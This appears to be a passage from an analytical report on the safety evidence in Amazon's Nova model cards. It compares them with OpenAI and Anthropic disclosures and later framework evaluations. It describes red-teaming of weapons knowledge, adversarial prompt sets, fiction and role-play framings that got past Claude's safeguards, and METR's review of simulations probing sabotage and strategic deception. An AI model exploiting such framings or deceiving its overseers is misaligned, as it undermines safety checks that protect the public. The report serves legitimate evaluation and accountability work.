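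The other three partners worked on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Deloitte's team, formerly Gryphon Scientific, asked the model 30 questions about scientific knowledge and reasoning that could help someone develop or use a biological weapon. The team judged the answers for accuracy and for usefulness to someone who wanted to do harm, then probed further where the first answer was potentially concerning. Thirty questions is a small sample, but the experts' follow-up could uncover things that a longer automated test would miss.

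The Gomes Group at Carnegie Mellon University combined automated tests with two non-automated assessments. It based three of the automated tests on a set of 39 hazardous chemicals. Another used 1,810 prompts, five for each of 362 common chemicals, to request the ratings in the NFPA diamond, the American label that warns emergency crews about a substance's dangers.

Amazon comes closest to giving a result from its outside testing when it describes the label test. It says accuracy was "consistent" whether the questions were asked singly or in a conversation, but doesn't give the figure. The figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because knowing that a chemical is flammable is useful for safety and is little evidence of whether a model would help someone misuse the chemical.

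Nemesys Insights, which assesses national security risks, handled the testing on radiological and nuclear materials. In the first exercise, eight experts in two teams spent six hours developing and refining plans for two scenarios in which groups or individuals try to obtain such materials illegally. Nemesys then tested the model's answers to set prompts and ran uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a harmful task with a model's help than without it.

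An uplift study is more informative than a knowledge test because it compares what people can do with and without the model. A model may answer a difficult question correctly and still add nothing to what a capable person could find in a library. With two teams and two scenarios, each team could have planned once with the model and once without it, but Amazon doesn't say whether Nemesys arranged the exercise that way or how many people took part in the uplift studies.

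Amazon Science also mentions working with outside companies on "model deception capabilities", which presumably means a model's ability to mislead people. The technical report does not describe that work.

### Responsible Scaling

Amazon gives no rule for what it would have done if one of these tests had found a dangerous ability. Such a rule would naturally belong in its paragraph on Responsible Scaling, because responsible scaling policies are meant to strengthen a developer's safeguards as the measured abilities of its models grow. Amazon accepts that more capable models bring more risk, but it doesn't set any level of ability at which it would add safeguards or stop.

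The promises the report cites were made elsewhere. They include the White House commitments described earlier and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI, though Amazon doesn't say what the code requires. Amazon was much more specific in *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a later submission under the same G7 process. There it says that it tests models against set thresholds and puts safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches one.

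The paragraph ends with the METR partnership, whose stated purpose is to "enrich" Amazon's objectives for controllability. That wording doesn't commit Amazon to letting METR test a model before release or to publishing METR's findings. METR describes its past work with Amazon and four other developers as a pilot of "frontier risk assessments". It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. METR may have examined the first Nova models privately, but none of the evaluations listed in its *Featured Research*, which run to September 2026, covers a Nova model.

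## What the report shows about safety, compared with other model cards

Amazon comes closest to a safety claim in the report's abstract, where it says the models were "built responsibly". This describes how Amazon worked, but judging whether the finished models were safe requires the results of its safety tests, and Amazon publishes almost none of them. The abstract ends with a list of the results in the report, from core capabilities to human evaluation, that doesn't include safety.

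The Nova report describes Amazon's safety tests without giving the results, and the dispute is over whether such a description can support a claim of safety. It can support the weaker claim that Amazon, by bringing in specialists to attack its models, probably found and fixed more problems than a company that didn't. But Amazon could have published the same description if the models had done badly, so it doesn't show how well they did.

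### The missing results

Amazon names three public benchmarks for bias, toxicity and unsafe answers to images, but reports no scores on them. ActiveFence wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts. Amazon does not say how many of them produced prohibited answers, so the success rate could have been 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

The tests on weapons have the same gap. Deloitte's specialists followed up on potentially concerning answers, which suggests there were some. Amazon doesn't say how many, or what the specialists found. It gives no outcome for Nemesys's uplift studies either. The closest it comes to reporting a result is a remark, without figures, about the chemical label test.

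Amazon also sets no capability threshold for adding safeguards or stopping. Without one, even a full set of scores would be hard to use, because outsiders couldn't tell which score should have delayed the launch. Amazon gives no overall conclusion either, such as a statement that its testers looked for dangerous abilities and found none that mattered.

### How far Amazon's position can be defended

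Amazon doesn't explain the omission, so any defence of it is guesswork. The easiest defence is that Amazon named its partners and described much of what they did. Deloitte and Carnegie Mellon University have reputations to protect and would presumably object to a false account of their work. This makes it less likely that any tests were invented, but bad results could still have gone unpublished.

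A better defence is that Nova Pro was weaker than the best models already on sale, especially on hard science questions. If a stronger model gave little help to someone planning an attack, the weaker one probably didn't give much either. This is fairly persuasive for weapons of mass destruction, where the worry is what a model knows and can explain. It is much less persuasive for hate speech, leaked personal data or bias, which depend on how a developer trains and filters a model, so a weaker model with poor safeguards can be worse on all of these.

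A detailed account of which questions about pathogens a model answered well could help someone who wants to cause harm, and Amazon's promises to the White House and at Seoul both allowed for this risk. But a total score reveals very little, and Amazon later published such scores for Nova Pro. The risk also doesn't justify withholding results from a toxicity benchmark that anyone can download.

In December 2024, Amazon could reasonably leave out thresholds because the Seoul deadline for a safety framework was still two months away. The missing results are harder to excuse because the White House commitments included reporting them.

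*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies generally publish less about risks than about capabilities because good capability scores help to sell a model, while risk results could expose its developer to lawsuits. This explanation would fit Amazon's report, which gives many performance results and few on safety, but nobody has shown that it was Amazon's reason.

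### Two other cards from 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models appear in Amazon's performance tables, also published safety documents. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated August, four months before the Nova launch. A system card is a longer kind of model card that also covers safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published in October, covers the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

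| | Amazon: Nova | OpenAI: GPT-4o | Anthropic: upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scores | None | Yes, mostly for voice | Yes, for refusals |
| Threshold | None | No release above "medium" risk | AI Safety Levels |
| Verdict | None | "Medium" risk overall | Level 2 |
| Outside testers | Four named partners | More than 100 individuals | US and UK government institutes; METR |

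OpenAI concentrated on GPT-4o's new ability to listen and speak, and gave before-and-after figures for several safeguards. An early version correctly refused to identify a person by voice 83 per cent of the time, and the released version did so 98 per cent of the time. On questions that invite a guess about a speaker, such as how intelligent the person sounds or what accent they have, correct responses rose from 60 to 84 per cent. OpenAI published the last figure even though it showed that about one response in six was still wrong.

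OpenAI also describes its outside testing in enough detail for readers to judge its relevance. The testers spoke 45 languages between them and worked in four phases from March to June 2024. For each phase, OpenAI lists how many people took part and how finished the model was. Amazon doesn't specify which versions of Nova its partners tested.

Anthropic published a safety result on which its new model did worse than the old one. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 89.2 per cent of a set of toxic prompts, down from 96.4 per cent for its predecessor. It also wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts from the same source, 5.3 per cent compared with 11.0 per cent, so it had become more helpful but less cautious. Amazon studied the same trade-off for Nova, but its report doesn't show what balance Amazon reached.

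Anthropic was less forthcoming about its red teaming. It tested fourteen policy areas in six languages and reported that overall harm rates were "similar to, but slightly improved over" those of the earlier model, without giving the rates. It did report that both new models struggled with requests framed as fiction, role-play or art, a weakness that a customer could act on even without numbers.

Anthropic rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new ability to operate a computer at level 2 on its own scale of AI Safety Levels, under which more dangerous abilities require stricter safeguards. It said it had found no indicators of catastrophic risk. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the model as a whole, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, a catalogue entry hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

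Readers could also check Anthropic's account of Claude against an outside source, and they had no such source for Nova. The American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested the upgraded model before its release and published an overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. A technical report by US AISI (2024) runs to more than 40 pages and covers hacking, software and AI development, and how well Anthropic's safeguards worked.

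Neither card proves that its model was safe. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose their own tests and did much of the evaluation themselves. But both gave critics something specific to dispute, and they published before Amazon did, so Amazon had recent examples to follow.

### Stanford's transparency scores

Amazon's silence was common in the industry. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure. They found that only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested their model's risks before release and reported the results at release, while 12 had disclosed tests of capabilities.

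Amazon scored 39 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, just below the average of 40.69. IBM scored highest, with 95, and Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with 14 each. Amazon had scored 12 in the 2023 edition. Its score fell two points between 2024 and 2025, while the average fell about 17. Comparisons between years are rough because more than half of the 2025 questions were new.

These scores are for Nova Premier, not the models in the 2024 report, because Wan and colleagues assessed each company on its flagship model as of May 2025. The index's two earlier editions came out in October 2023 and May 2024, before Nova existed. The index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are, so a company that published alarming results could still get full marks.

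On the five questions about risk, Amazon earned two points, Anthropic and OpenAI earned three each, and Google, assessed on Gemini 2.5, earned one. Amazon's points were for listing the risks it considered and naming its outside evaluators. Stanford CRFM, which scored each item, gave Amazon zeros for three omissions. Amazon published figures for weapons, hacking, AI research and harmful content, but none for fairness, robustness or privacy, which were also on its list of risks. It didn't disclose the terms on which the outside evaluators worked, such as who controlled publication. It also didn't report test results with and without its safeguards, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the safeguards helped.

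The same scoring includes one figure that may cover the 2024 models. Amazon told Stanford that, according to its service card for Premier, Nova models on average respond safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts in a private set of about 2,400. Because this is an average, one of the models could do worse. A rate just above 90 per cent would also mean more than 200 unsafe responses, and Amazon doesn't say how serious the unsafe responses were.

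### What Amazon published afterwards

Amazon's February 2025 Frontier Model Safety Framework set the thresholds that the 2024 report lacked. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, July 2025) applied the framework to Premier. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) applied it to Nova 2.0 Lite. Amazon employees wrote both papers, and Amazon published them after the models had launched.

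Under the framework, Amazon may not deploy a model that crosses any of three thresholds unless it adds appropriate safeguards:

- **Weapons:** the model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that goes materially beyond public sources and lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon.
- **Hacking:** the model lets a non-expert discover and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what public tools and research already allow.
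- **AI research:** the model can replace human researchers and fully automate the creation of frontier models that pose severe risks.

These thresholds are high. Neither paper gives a benchmark score or amount of uplift that would count as crossing one, so whether a model is "within safety thresholds" remains a matter of judgement.

Amazon used Nova Pro as a baseline in both papers. That gives readers numbers for one of the 2024 models, in per cent:

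| Test | What it measures | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to biological weapons | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP-Chem | Knowledge related to chemical weapons | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding the error in a laboratory procedure | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-bench | The same, with written answers | 10–11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology experiments | 15 | 30 | 29 |
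| Cybench, with guidance | Hacking exercises | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The WMDP questions have four options each, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Nova Pro answered many questions about hazardous facts correctly but was poor at correcting laboratory work, a skill that matters more to someone trying to make a weapon. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 per cent on the virology test, and Nova Pro scored below that. These figures are the best support for the argument that the 2024 models were too weak to add much danger. But they came out at least seven months after the launch, and the two papers contain no such scores for Micro or the first Lite.

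Premier scored above the experts' average on a virology test. Amazon didn't consider this score in its July 2025 verdict on Premier, because that evaluation didn't include the test. The score appeared six months later in the Nova 2 Lite paper, as a point of comparison.

### What Nemesys found

The evaluation of Premier also shows how much a description can leave out. Nemesys chose 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts blind-scored each response for accuracy, completeness and safety. This evaluation would sound reassuring if it were described in the style of the 2024 report.

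Nova Premier refused 17 per cent of the prompts outright and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It answered the other 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues put the failure rate in that category at 61 per cent.

The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this limited study that Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. Amazon judged Premier safe for public release. The two conclusions are compatible only because the threshold is so high that a model can answer dozens of questions experts think it should refuse and still count as safe.

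For Nova 2 Lite, Nemesys ran a much larger uplift study with nearly 800 participants. The study found that the model was below the weapons threshold overall but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of plans for radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on related topics, and again judged the model safe to release. Krishna and colleagues don't give the size of the improvement or say whether anyone repeated the study with the new safeguards.

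### METR's part, and the hacking tests

METR reviewed the evidence on automated AI research for both models. For Premier, it rescored the model's attempts at six research engineering tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. It also read logs from simulations in which several copies of a model worked together under pressure to misbehave. Amazon's automated judges had flagged behaviour in 56 per cent of Premier's scenarios and 33 per cent of Nova Pro's. METR saw no sign of sabotage or strategic deception in the logs it examined. However, Amazon's filters had been running, so METR recommended repeating some tests with them off in case they had masked the model's capabilities.

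METR concluded that neither model crossed the AI research threshold. For Nova 2 Lite, it based this mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. METR's conclusion covered only one of the three thresholds, but Amazon writes that external reviewers "concur" that each model is safe for public release. Amazon also told Stanford that it contracts and pays its outside evaluators, and listed METR among them, whereas METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies.

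Amazon's own security teams judged whether Premier reached the hacking threshold, and the Nova 2 Lite paper names no outside reviewer for that threshold either. Cybench has only 40 exercises, so Nova 2 Lite's improvement over Nova Pro, from 7.5 to 15 per cent, means it solved three more. By the formula in the 2024 report, the margin of error on the higher score is about 11 points, too wide to show that the newer model is better at hacking. Amazon told Stanford that Premier scored about 80 per cent on a private set of hacking exercises, more than ten times its Cybench score. The private exercises may have been easier, but Amazon hasn't explained the difference.
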